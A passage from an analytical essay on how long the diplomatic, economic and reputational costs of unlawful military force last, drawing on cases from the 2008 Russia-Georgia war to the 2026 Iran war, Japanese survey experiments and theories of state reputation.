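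Russia said it was defending its citizens and peacekeepers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia-Georgia Conflict in August 2008*, many governments blamed both sides but criticized Russia for using excessive force. An EU inquiry similarly found in 2009 that Georgia's attack had no legal justification and that Russia's response went far beyond reasonable defence.

Western governments suspended four main channels of cooperation.

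| Channel | Suspended | Reopened |
|---|---|---|
| EU talks on a partnership agreement | 1 September 2008 | EU agreed to restart on 14 November 2008 |
| Formal meetings of the NATO-Russia Council | August 2008 | 29 April 2009 |
| Military cooperation between NATO and Russia | August 2008 | Ministers approved it on 27 June 2009 |
| American agreement on civil nuclear trade | 8 September 2008 | President resubmitted it to Congress on 10 May 2010 |

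Two of the four had reopened by the end of April 2009, which gives a half-life of about eight months. The European Union was the quickest to return, although it had set the clearest condition. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency Conclusions* (2008) postponed meetings until Russian troops had withdrawn to the positions they held before 7 August. Russia did not meet that condition, but the talks resumed months before it announced bases for 3,700 soldiers in each region in February 2009. DW's *Russian Relations* (2008) reported that Poland had dropped its objection, leaving Lithuania opposed. Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the EU had chosen "dialogue and negotiation" over sanctions.

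NATO behaved similarly. It had ruled out "business as usual" after the invasion (Jamestown Foundation, 2009). In March 2009 Lithuania's foreign minister thought it too early to resume formal meetings of the NATO-Russia Council. Jamestown Foundation's *NATO-Russia Council to Resume Meetings in the Wake of April Summit* reports that most of his colleagues expected meetings to make Russia more cooperative, even though Russia's breaches had multiplied. After the ministers met on Corfu in June, NATO's secretary general announced that the Council was "back in gear" (NATO, 2009).

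Some observers wanted to exclude Russia from the Group of Eight, move the 2014 Winter Olympics from Sochi and keep Russia out of the World Trade Organization (WTO). None of this happened. Russia joined the WTO in 2012, and France signed a contract in 2011 to sell Russia two Mistral-class warships.

Russia's failure to win wide recognition for Abkhazia and South Ossetia is one loss that has lasted. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan endorsed its military action but refused to recognize the two territories, and only a handful of states ever did.

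### Whether Moscow concluded that costs are temporary

The American "reset" completed Russia's return to normal relations after the 2008 war in Georgia. Barack Obama met President Dmitry Medvedev in Moscow in July 2009, and in April 2010 they signed a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Kagan (2018), in *Believe it or not, Trump is following a familiar script on Russia*, argues that Putin was rewarded for the war. He cites the memoir of Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, for the claim that the reset's basic ideas took shape in response to the war. Obama's advisers had concluded that better relations would prevent further confrontations.

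The best evidence of what Russian leaders concluded dates from 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion of Ukraine, when Putin asked his Security Council whether to recognize two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine. According to the Kremlin's *Security Council meeting* (2022), Medvedev expected "overwhelming" pressure but predicted that Western governments would eventually "get tired of this situation" and ask for talks. He said this had happened in 2008 and 2009: "They came to us and suggested resuming relations across the board."

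Medvedev had been president during the Georgian war, so he knew what Western governments had offered. But the Kremlin broadcast the meeting, and Putin had very likely already made up his mind, so Medvedev may have been defending a decision more than shaping it. He also mentioned learning over 14 years how to resist pressure, which must include the sanctions after Crimea that Western governments had never lifted. The transcript shows that a senior official believed in 2022 that costs fade. No comparable record exists from before the annexation of Crimea, the decision that the quick return to normal relations after 2008 might have influenced most directly.

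Former American officials have filled that gap with inference. In the Atlantic Council's *The 2008 Russo-Georgian War* (2021), Matthew Bryza, who had worked on Georgia for the Bush administration, wrote that Putin "could only have concluded" that invading Ukraine would be worthwhile. Alexander Vershbow, a former ambassador to Russia, wrote more cautiously that one "can only speculate" whether a firmer response would have prevented the events of 2014.

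A mild response over Georgia could explain why Putin thought he could get away with taking Crimea, but not why he wanted it. McFaul explains the motive by pointing to the protests against Russia's fraudulent parliamentary elections of 2011, after which Putin presented the United States as an enemy to justify his rule. The immediate trigger was the fall of Yanukovych, which had little to do with Georgia.

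The response in 2008 also included substantial support for Georgia. Thirty-eight countries and 15 international organizations pledged about $4.5 billion to rebuild the country. Russia wanted its president, Mikheil Saakashvili, gone, but he remained in office until after his party lost the 2012 election. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, argues that even half-hearted Western support deterred Putin from overthrowing the Georgian government. If so, Moscow had reason to expect the West to come to a neighbour's aid even when it would not punish Russia for long.

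In The Cipher Brief's *Russia's Invasion of Georgia Should Have Been a Wake Up Call*, one contributor says that Western governments also learned from Georgia, and so responded harder in 2022, and with weapons. Medvedev's forecast has come partly true, since the United States opened talks with Russia three years after the 2022 invasion, but the sanctions have mostly tightened. The quick return to normal relations after 2008 probably made Russian leaders more confident that they could wait out a Western reaction and misled them about how strong the next one would be.

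### Why some losses fade faster

**A change of leader.** In Western Europe, opinion of the United States recovered when Obama replaced Bush. RFE/RL (2009) also dates the improvement between NATO and Russia to Obama's arrival, and a president's decision revived the nuclear agreement. But the Council accepted the occupation of Iraq while Bush, Chirac and Schröder were all in office, and the EU restarted its talks with Russia before Obama took over. When the attacking state changes leaders, other states can blame the old one. A new leader in a punishing state, as in the United States in 2009 and 2025, is less attached to the punishment. Russia has benefited only from new leaders in the states punishing it, because Putin has remained in charge throughout.

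**The violator's usefulness.** Russia's usefulness explains the return to cooperation after the Georgia war better than a change of leader does. NATO needed help in Afghanistan, and says it kept working with Russia against drugs and terrorism even during the freeze. Obama (2010), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement*, justified reviving the nuclear agreement on the grounds that Georgia "need no longer be considered an obstacle" and that Russia was cooperating enough on Iran. Russia was also useful in 2014, when it supplied roughly a third of the EU's gas and took part in the negotiations with Iran, but Western governments still kept their sanctions for years. They protected the useful dealings by leaving gas out of the sanctions and continuing the Iran talks. In 2015, European companies agreed to build a second Nord Stream gas pipeline from Russia.

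Costs tended to last longer where fighting continued than where only an occupation did, even though an occupation, unlike a single raid, renews the offence every day. Thousands of Russian soldiers were still in Georgia ten years after the war (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2018), but the EU stopped making a Russian withdrawal the condition for partnership talks after ten weeks. That war lasted five days and killed about 600 people, according to the two sides' combined counts. Fighting in eastern Ukraine went on for eight years after 2014 and killed about 14,000 people, and the EU tied its sectoral sanctions to the peace agreements meant to end it. In Iraq, the long insurgency likewise delayed the recovery in opinion. This pattern favours the outcomes account, although the annexation of Crimea was also a more serious breach than anything Russia did in Georgia.

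There is little evidence about how long penalties last after short attacks. Other governments responded to the US invasions of Grenada and Panama and the US strikes on Iran in June 2025 with votes or statements, but imposed almost no penalties whose duration could be measured. The response may have been mild because the attacks were short, but American power could explain it just as well.

### Every kind of cost by duration

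The table runs roughly from the shortest losses to those with no end in sight. Credibility comes last because it has no agreed indicator.

| Kind of cost | Case | How long it lasted | What ended it or kept it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Turkey's airspace, 2003 | Three weeks after the failed vote | A second vote in parliament |
| Security Council cooperation | United States after Iraq | Nine weeks | Iraq needed a government and oil sales |
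| Bases | Spain, 2026 | Base agreement renewed by June | Both governments wanted to keep the bases |
| Private boycott | French wine, 2003 | About six months, or no effect at all | Shoppers' anger |
| Suspended talks | Russia after Georgia | Ten weeks to 20 months | Afghanistan, Iran and energy |
| UN votes | Russia over Ukraine | Support for demanding withdrawal fell by a third in two years | Weariness and the American reversal |
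| Public opinion | United States in Western Europe | About six years | A new American president |
| Memberships | Russia | Five years for its first suspension at the Council of Europe, and no return to the G8 | Missing Russian contributions at the Council, no such need in the G8 |
| Allied troops | France and Germany in Iraq | They never came | A violent occupation and hostile voters |
| Official sanctions | Russia since Crimea | Since 2014, and much heavier since 2022 | Continued fighting |
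| Recognition of gains | Abkhazia and South Ossetia | Since 2008 | Withholding it costs other states little |
| New alliances | Finland and Sweden in NATO | No end date | A treaty and fear of Russia |
| Credibility | Russia and the United States | Unknown | Nobody can observe it directly |

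## Case comparisons and experiments: illegality or outcomes?

Losses abroad lasted longest where the fighting continued, as the outcomes account predicts. But the longest wars covered so far, in Iraq and Ukraine, also began without authorization, so they cannot show whether the breach of law or the bad result did more damage. Unlawful raids that worked and lawful wars that went wrong provide better evidence.

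### Sorting the cases

In the table, a good outcome means that the attacker quickly achieved its stated aim and that no long war or collapse followed.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | Gulf War 1991 | Korea 1950–53, Libya 2011 |
| Not authorized | Osirak 1981, Kosovo 1999, Syrian reactor 2007, Crimea 2014, Iran June 2025, Venezuela January 2026 | Iraq 2003, Ukraine 2022, Iran from February 2026 |

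Some of these placements are open to dispute. The strikes of June 2025 looked like a quick success, but the United States attacked Iran again eight months later, partly over the same nuclear programme. President Trump said in November 2026 that his country had won the second war. The historian Max Boot had already judged in June, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Was It Worth It?*, that the war was not worth it, because the deal that paused it gave Iran sanctions relief, reconstruction money and the power to charge ships for using the Strait of Hormuz. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, thought Iran was dictating the terms of peace. The deal had expired by 20 August (MacCammon, 2026, *The Iran peace deal expires*), and the dispute over the nuclear programme was still unresolved a week later (Ben Ari, 2026, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz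 is disrupted*).

The heaviest losses are in the lower right-hand cell, which seems to support the outcomes account. But the United States and its friends carried out most of the attacks in the other cells, so alignment could produce a similar pattern. The individual cases are more informative.

### Two Israeli raids on reactors

Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, in a single air raid on 7 June 1981, before Iraq had loaded it with fuel. Israel had publicly warned in July 1980 that it would react to the reactor, and in October its cabinet secretly decided to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. The strike was preventive, and few governments accepted Israel's reason for it. A delegate told the UN Security Council that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had refuted the Israeli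 claims. Iraq had accepted inspections, which had found nothing improper.

Twelve days after Israel's raid on Osirak, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. According to the online encyclopedia Palquest, the resolution "strongly" condemned the attack, told Israel not to repeat it and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak*, which draws on British archives, quotes a remark attributed to the American defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that Israel's prime minister "must have lost control of his senses".

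The resolution contained no sanctions because the American ambassador had negotiated them out. Washington did suspend delivery of four F-16 fighters "for the time being", according to Time's *Attack - and Fallout*, which also predicted that Congress would tactfully avoid acting. The suspension ended on 17 August, ten weeks after the raid. Its length overstates the penalty for Osirak, because the Reagan administration had held back more aircraft in response to Israel's bombing of Beirut in July.

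The United States, Israel's closest ally, thus joined in the condemnation, which alignment alone would not predict, but it also kept the penalty small. American opinion of the raid later improved for reasons unrelated to the law, after Iraq had become an enemy. Following the 1991 Gulf War, the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, sent the officer who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor with his thanks. Later research suggests that the raid had pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons programme, so whether it succeeded depends on when one judges it.

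On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied having a reactor, cleared the site and did not ask the Security Council to condemn the attack. Almost no government protested except North Korea, which had helped to build the reactor. The raid was as unauthorized and as successful as the one on Osirak, but Israel faced almost no consequences abroad. The most obvious difference is that Syria preferred to keep quiet, although it was also more isolated in 2007 than Iraq had been in 1981.

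### Kosovo: "illegal but legitimate"

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999 to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Russia and China would have vetoed a Security Council resolution authorizing the campaign, so NATO did not ask for one. Two days into the bombing, Russia asked the Council to demand a halt and lost by 12 votes to 3. An independent commission chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham called the war "illegal but legitimate" in 2000. The commission considered it illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

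All 19 NATO members supported the campaign, and after Yugoslavia gave in, the Council authorized a peacekeeping force. Americans made up about a seventh of its 50,000 soldiers, compared with 92 per cent of the foreign troops in Iraq in 2007. The United States therefore lost very little allied help by acting without a mandate. This fits the theories of Thompson and Voeten, in which reassurance matters more than legal permission. It also fits the alignment account, because the allies had their own reasons to stop a war and a refugee crisis in Europe.

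Russia broke off most of its cooperation with NATO, but sent troops to the peacekeeping force that summer and had resumed regular contacts by the following year. China had condemned the war from the start, but acted against the United States only after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade on 7 May and killed three Chinese journalists. Crowds then attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts and talks on joining the World Trade Organization. The two governments reached a trade agreement that November. China had acted after its citizens were killed, although the war was no more unlawful than before.

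### Libya and Korea: authorized wars that went badly

On 17 March 2011 the Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. NATO led an air campaign that continued until rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Sweden joined the campaign. Germany withdrew its ships from NATO's operation in the Mediterranean, which is more evidence that it would have stayed out of Iraq in 2003 even with a mandate. Libya later fell into civil war.

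No government expelled or sanctioned a NATO member, or refused it bases, because of Libya's collapse. The clearest loss was in the Security Council, where Russia and China cited Libya when they vetoed a resolution on Syria that October. They complained that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one to overthrow a government. Russia might have vetoed the resolution anyway, because Syria's government was its client.

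In an older case, the Korean War, the Security Council recommended in 1950 that members help South Korea against the North's invasion, while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. Sixteen states sent combat units, and most still had them there when the war ended in stalemate three years later. Many of the partners that joined the unauthorized war in Iraq left early. But other differences could also explain this, since most of the states in Korea feared the Soviet Union, and South Korea had a government and an army to defend. Both wars are consistent with the idea that a mandate protects an attacker from the consequences of failure, but two cases cannot establish it.

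### Muted reactions to the raid on Venezuela

The American raid that seized Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 included bombing sites in and around Caracas. A Venezuelan official put the deaths at 40 or more, according to Harrison and Robertson's *Reactions to the U.S. Operation in Venezuela, from Latin America and Beyond*. At the Security Council two days later, the American ambassador called the raid a "surgical law enforcement operation".

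Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Spain jointly rejected the raid. Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guyana and Paraguay welcomed it or its result. Twenty-six of the European Union's 27 members called for restraint and respect for international law, but noted that they had never accepted Maduro's claim to be president. The assets Switzerland froze were Maduro's.

Bloomberg Government's *US Allies Offer Muted Response After Trump's Venezuela Raid* (2026) reported that Japan, South Korea, Australia and Thailand avoided condemning the raid. EUISS, the European Union's security think tank, found "strategic silence" in much of Africa and the Arab world. Even Algeria, an old friend of Venezuela, issued no statement. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, had called the emergency meeting of the Council but soon telephoned Trump to calm relations and secured an invitation to the White House.

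Chile provides a good test of the alignment account. Its outgoing left-wing president, Gabriel Boric, called sovereignty a red line, while José Antonio Kast, the right-wing president-elect, called Maduro's arrest "great news". Both were judging the same breach and result on behalf of the same country, so neither illegality nor outcomes can explain why they disagreed.

The muted response is harder to interpret. The operation was over within hours, so other governments learned of the breach and its success at the same time. Many also disliked Maduro, and a government can welcome a dictator's fall without approving of how it happened. EUISS contrasts South Africa's condemnation with the silence of Nigeria, which had faced American pressure over religious violence and reported American strikes on its territory. South Africa's relations with Washington were already bad.

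Reactions to the June 2025 strikes on Iran separate the two accounts better, because the first statements came before anyone knew how much damage the bombs had done. Associated Press' *Nations around the world react to U.S. strikes on Iran* (2025) shows that America's allies were already restrained, which cannot have been a response to success. Keir Starmer said that the United States had acted to "alleviate" the Iranian threat, and Japan's prime minister declined to say whether he supported the strikes. Saudi Arabia had condemned Israel for bombing Iran's nuclear sites, but expressed only "deep concern" when the United States bombed them days later. The target was the same and the legal arguments were similar, but Saudi Arabia depended on the United States for its defence.

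### Costs before and after the result

Some refusals came before the outcome, so the outcome cannot have caused them. Turkey refused to admit American troops in 2003 before the invasion began, and Spain and Britain refused the use of their bases at the start of the Iran war. The middle column of the table lists losses that came before anyone could know the result.

| Case | Before the result was known | Afterwards |
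|---|---|---|
| Iraq 2003 | No northern front, no French or German help, a collapse in European opinion | Partners withdrew troops, and opinion fell again after a brief recovery |
| Ukraine 2022 | Frozen reserves, banks cut off from SWIFT, expulsions | Oil price cap, further sanctions, new NATO members |
| Iran 2026 | Spanish bases closed, British bases restricted | Further falls in opinion in several countries, new defence ties in the Gulf |

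Ukraine is the strongest example. Western governments imposed the financial sanctions within days, when many of them expected Kyiv to fall and so were punishing an attack they thought would succeed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs contrasts this "swift and severe" reaction with the one in 2014. These governments may still have been acting on forecasts of the outcome, as Chirac did over Iraq, since even a quick Russian victory would have done terrible harm.

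The European sanctions of 2014 fit the outcomes account better. On 6 March EU leaders threatened economic measures if Russia further destabilized Ukraine. When Russia annexed Crimea twelve days later, they imposed only the mild first round of sanctions. On 17 July a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. The EU adopted its sectoral sanctions within two weeks.

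If the annexation alone had been enough, these sanctions would have come in March. But Russia had also been arming separatists in eastern Ukraine since the spring, a further breach of law, and the United States had placed its first sectoral restrictions on Russian banks and energy companies on 16 July, the day before the crash. Sanctions were therefore already getting harsher before MH17. The deaths probably persuaded reluctant European governments to accept sanctions that would hurt their own exporters. As with the embassy in Belgrade, the reaction became much stronger when the victims included citizens of states outside the war.

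### Did the costs of the Iran war rise?

The war that began in February 2026 was still unsettled in November. Iran attacked a record 37 ships in October and sent drones against Bahrain three times within a few days in November, according to iDNES.cz's *Trump chce válku s uzavřít. Teherán ale pokračuje v útocích na lodě*. If the damage to a state's foreign relations comes from bad outcomes, other governments should have become less cooperative as the months passed.

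The evidence is mixed. In Europe the sharpest refusals came at the start, and Britain relaxed its refusal on the second day. Spain renewed its base agreement in June, while the war was still unresolved. Opinion worsened during the first weeks in eight of the countries Pew surveyed, but no later survey shows whether the decline continued.

Change was more visible in the Gulf, where the war did the most damage outside Iran. iDNES.cz cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that economies there would shrink by almost 5 per cent on average in 2026, and reports that Qatar's state revenue fell by 42 per cent in the first half of the year. In August, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War at Six Months* described the region's relationship with the United States as transformed. The same month Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Turkey signed a mutual defence pact, and in November Pakistan announced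 it was sending troops to Saudi Arabia, according to the newsletter *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*.

The pact may be the first important setback for the United States caused by the length of the war. But Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had signed a defence agreement in September 2025, before the war, and the Pakistani troops were there to help defend against missiles and drones from the Houthis in Yemen. The United States was also escorting ships through the strait, with more than 4,000 crossings in recent months. Gulf governments had more reason to resent American policy than in February, but they also needed the American navy more.

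Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Lầu Năm Góc ước tính chi phí cho xung đột tại Iran* reported that a Pentagon official put military spending on the Iran war at $48.3 billion by 13 November, compared with an earlier congressional estimate of $38 billion up to 1 August. So far, the length of the war has increased military spending far more than it has increased the penalties that other states impose.

### Experiments on the Japanese public

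Real wars differ in many ways at once, so researchers can invent scenarios that differ in only one. For *An ‘A’ for Effort* (2013), the political scientists Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda described hypothetical American operations to about 2,000 people in Japan, varying what the Security Council did. In one scenario, a dictator in an oil-rich Middle Eastern country orders mass killings, refugees flee, and the United States asks the Council to authorize force. Another scenario involves piracy.

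Security Council approval raised support, but a Russian or Chinese veto barely lowered it. Tago (2015) found in *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* that support fell when the United States withdrew its own draft resolution. In related experiments, telling people that other countries would send troops did not significantly increase support.

Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, repeated the dictator scenario with 2,149 people in September 2014 and 1,257 in January 2018, and added British and French vetoes. In every version, the United States attacked regardless of what the Council did. The table gives the percentage who supported the attack and the percentage who would send Japanese forces. A dash means that the 2018 survey did not include that version.

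| What happened at the Council | Attack, 2014 | Japanese forces, 2014 | Attack, 2018 | Japanese forces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous approval | 52 | 38 | 63 | 54 |
| Russian veto | 51 | 35 | – | – |
| Chinese veto | 48 | 30 | – | – |
| British veto | 41 | 25 | – | – |
| French veto | 38 | 23 | 45 | 39 |
| United States withdrew its draft | 36 | 23 | 35 | 28 |

The attack in this scenario lacked the Council's approval, so it was unlawful whichever country had blocked approval. If respondents had cared only about the law, a Russian veto would have reduced support as much as a French one. They seem to have treated an objection from an American ally as a warning and one from a rival as routine. In 1999 the expected vetoes were Russian and Chinese, and NATO's war over Kosovo lost few supporters. In 2003 France threatened a veto and the United States gave up on its draft resolution,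 the two situations in which an attack was least popular in the 2014 experiment.

The Council's decision changed respondents' views of the attack's legality, its legitimacy and whether it served the world or American interests, but hardly affected how expensive, long or bloody they expected it to be. This supports the illegality account more than the idea that approval reassures people about a war's consequences, although respondents also thought the attack more likely to fail without the Council's approval. Findings on legality also differ somewhat between studies. Tago reported in 2015 that approval changed perceptions of political legitimacy but not of legality.

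These samples came from internet panels and do not represent the whole Japanese population. Japan also has a pacifist constitution and unusual confidence in the United Nations, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere, although experiments in Brazil and China found that UN approval raised support for using force there too. More importantly for the outcomes account, the scenarios ended as the attack began, so they can show that approval matters while the result is unknown, but not whether respondents would have forgiven an unapproved war that succeeded.

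An experiment during the Iran war gave less support to the illegality account. Stanford Japan Barometer's *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran* describes how researchers asked Japanese respondents in March 2026 whether to send forces to the Strait of Hormuz. Support averaged 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 4. Telling some respondents that many observers considered the American strikes illegal and that most European allies were staying out hardly changed their answers. A reminder of Japan's dependence on Gulf oil raised support by 0.12 points, and by 0.28 when the text also argued against sending forces. The legal message may have had little effect because people had already heard it in the news, or because those who objected to the war were already against taking part.

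A former Japanese diplomat wrote in Pacific Forum's *A view from Tokyo* (2026) that the law had mattered to earlier wars. He thought even the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed a minimum sense of legal compliance, because Washington cited the 1990 resolution, and that this helped it win support. Governments may notice such legal arguments more than the public does.

### Strong cases win approval

A more general objection to comparing real wars is that the Security Council tends to approve a war when the reason for it is clear, the aims are limited and many states want to help, and wars tend to go well under the same conditions. The lack of authorization may therefore be only a sign of the problems that cause both the bad result and the hostile reaction.

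Acting without approval can itself cause a bad outcome. Turkey's refusal in 2003 deprived the United States of a front, and research that Matsumura and Tago cite finds that a lack of foreign support makes military failure more likely. Comparing only wars with equally bad results would therefore understate the harm done by illegality.

The Japanese experiments avoid the problem because they randomly assigned the version each person read. The crisis and the American case for war were identical, but support was 16 points lower in the 2014 experiment, and 28 points lower in the 2018 one, among people who read that the United States had withdrawn its draft than among those who read that the Council had approved it. A weak case cannot explain these gaps, but the experiments measured opinions about a hypothetical war, not government decisions such as closing an airfield.

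Appel (2012), in *In the Court of World Opinion*, examined 344 international crises between 1946 and 2005. He coded whether each side had a legal right to defend itself and whether the United Nations or a regional organization had supported it or condemned its opponent. To avoid a circular result, he did not count the Council's own authorization as a source of that right. Among states that had started a crisis, those with the right had a 41 per cent chance of such support, and those without it had a 21 per cent chance. For their opponents, the figures were 31 per cent with the right and 17 per cent without it.

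These estimates account for military strength, type of government and the seriousness of the crisis, but not for how convincing each state's case was in other respects. The support they measure is mostly resolutions and statements, which require little of the states that make them. A major power that started a crisis with a minor one was also 68 per cent more likely to win support. Appel does not claim that law outweighs strategic interests.

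### How far each account explains the record

The illegality account is best at explaining what governments say and what they refuse at the start. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Mexico, Spain and Uruguay voted to condemn Russia in March 2022 and also condemned or rejected the American raid on Venezuela, so their friendships do not explain both positions. The account is much worse at explaining penalties, since only Spain among the seven sanctioned Russia and none sanctioned the United States.

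The outcomes account explains why partners left Iraq and why European governments accepted heavier sanctions in 2014. Visible harm, especially to a third state's own citizens, seems to matter more than failure. The account does not explain why NATO members faced so little penalty abroad for Libya's collapse.

Alignment explains the size of the penalties better than either rival account, but it does not explain all of them, since the United States withheld aircraft from Israel and Spain closed its bases to the United States. Law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggested that the West responded mildly to the Iran war partly because governments have become dissatisfied with the ban on force itself. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* answers that the overwhelming majority of the UN's 193 members still have an interest in the ban, and that many made this clear in their responses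 to the war. Japan joined the sanctions on Russia for breaking the ban in 2022 but declined to judge the American strikes of 2025.

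## Studies of reputation: does unlawful force weaken a state's word elsewhere?

A government that stays silent about an attack, as Japan did over Iran in 2025, may still trust the attacker less afterwards. Trust can be lost without a vote or sanction, and the loss shows later, when other governments refuse an agreement, ask for more in return or insist on more inspections.

The question is whether a state that uses force unlawfully finds other governments less willing to sign or rely on agreements about other matters, such as trade, arms or climate. A government's refusal to deal with that state is evidence of lost trust only if the government doubts that the state would keep its promises. For example, a government that boycotts an invader's oil may still be quite sure that the invader would deliver it.

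### One reputation or many

Andrew Guzman, whose theory of compliance rests mainly on reputation, thinks that a breach in one field makes a state look somewhat less reliable in others. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, quotes him comparing this effect to ripples on a lake, which weaken with distance from the point of impact. If he is right, an unlawful war should somewhat reduce trust in a state's promises about tariffs, though less than trust in its promises about borders.

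Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that the harm to a state's reputation is usually limited, because a state has many reputations. The burden of keeping an agreement rises and falls, and a state breaks the agreement when the burden exceeds the benefit. High unemployment, for example, makes low tariffs harder to defend but has little effect on a fishing treaty. A breach therefore gives others reason to doubt a second agreement only if the same kind of pressure affects both, and if the violator values the second no more than the one it broke. They compare the violator to a teenager who botches a website. A neighbour who has known him for years will not let him teach programming but will still trust him to look after the house.

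Governments usually go to war because they fear for their security or want territory. These motives have little to do with the pressures that lead them to raise tariffs or burn more coal, but they are directly relevant to promises about borders, ceasefires and disarmament.

Downs and Jones also offer a way to tell lost trust from punishment. A state that doubts its partner cuts back where the next breach would hurt itself most, while a state that wants to punish cuts back where it will hurt the violator most. By this test, freezing Russia's reserves in 2022 was punishment. Europe's retreat from Russian gas is harder to classify, because Europeans wanted to deprive Russia of income and feared that it would cut them off. Russia stopped deliveries to several countries that year, which would have damaged its reputation as a gas supplier even without an invasion.

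Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, accepts that a state may have several reputations but argues that reputation still matters, since a state with a good name in trade has a reason to protect it there. In his model, a war might reveal little for a different reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that other governments expect a reliable state to keep a rule if its loss from complying is no more than 10, and an unreliable state to keep it only if the loss is no more than 4. A state that breaks the rule to avoid a loss of 7 looks unreliable. If the loss would have been 12, both kinds would have broken the rule, so observers learn nothing. An attack by a government that believes its survival is at stake therefore reveals little about whether it would keep a promise that is easy to keep, while an attack for a small gain reveals more.

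Brewster asks whose reputation is at stake, since treaties bind states but governments decide whether to keep them. Her example is the American treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. If other states blamed the Bush administration, voters could restore trust by electing a different one. If they blamed the voters, restoring trust would take several moderate governments. If they blamed a constitution that leaves the president great freedom in wartime, a new president would change little. A reputation based on the constitution lasts longest but does least to deter violations, because no president can do much to improve or damage it. European opinion of the United States recovered after Obama's election, which suggests that many people had blamed Bush. When another president attacks without authorization, as in 2025 and 2026, other governments have more reason to blame the presidency itself.

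Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, doubts that a breach always lowers trust in other fields. A newly elected Green government might break a trade agreement because the agreement restricted environmental rules, and then keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. Brewster adds that scholars who cannot measure reputation can use it to explain any result.

### Broken alliances and new ones

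The nearest statistical work concerns military alliances. The political scientist Douglas Gibler found in 2008 that states that had honoured their alliances were more likely to find new partners. He measured violations during a leader's time in office, so his results concern the reputation of leaders more than of states. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, object that he did not consider how power and democracy affect whether states form alliances. The objection matters for great powers, which may find allies despite a bad record because their protection is valuable.

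LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that governments judge a broken alliance in context and discount breaches committed in "harder times". Guzman similarly argues that observers learn little from a breach that almost any state would have committed.

Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, ask why governments sign alliances with states known to break them. They examined offensive and defensive alliances between 1919 and 2001 and found that governments with unreliable allies spread their risk. These governments tended to choose alliances with three or more members, where one default does less damage, and signed more alliances as insurance. Narang and LeVeck also cite Michaela Mattes, who found that partners of previously unreliable states write more precise treaties, link them to other issues and set up more joint military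 institutions. A bad record may therefore change the terms of an agreement without preventing it, so counting the agreements a state signs after an unlawful war would miss this kind of loss.

These studies examine broken alliances, which mostly involve a state failing to fight when it had promised to. They don't measure the effect of unlawful force, where the usual complaint is that a state fought despite promising not to. They show that governments remember conduct under one agreement when they negotiate another of the same kind, which fits both Guzman's argument and that of Downs and Jones.

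Mark Crescenzi, also a political scientist, has studied both broken alliances and violence. With colleagues he found that broken alliances affect later ones, and he modelled how that effect fades with time. His work on violence is closer to the question here because it concerns what states learn from an opponent's behaviour towards others. According to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, he found that states with violent pasts are more likely to enter new military disputes, which he attributes to opponents finding it harder to compromise with them. But a violent past can include lawful wars, and he measured conflict rather than the loss of treaties.

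### An experiment on promises of restraint

Cebul and colleagues start from the premise that a state making demands must convince the other side both that refusal will bring punishment and that agreement will not. Military power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so, because a strong state can easily come back and demand more.

A survey experiment in March 2018 presented 1,028 American adults with a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. It promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees and threatens to harass American forces if it refuses. Some respondents read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands, while others read that China had pressed Vietnam for more concessions after the agreement. The description of the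 military balance also varied at random.

Among people who had read about the pressure on Vietnam, confidence in China's promise averaged about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who had read that China kept the agreement averaged about 2.1 and were about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. China's record with Vietnam had no measurable effect on belief in its threats. Chinese military superiority made the threats more believable and lowered confidence in the promise by about 0.2 points.

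The experiment compared keeping an agreement with trying to reopen it. China had not attacked Vietnam in either version, so the experiment did not test whether using force destroys trust in a state's promises. The agreement and the new demand both concerned disputed islands, and the experiment did not cover trade or climate. An actual attack would presumably have lowered confidence in a promise of restraint further, but nobody can calculate from these figures by how much.

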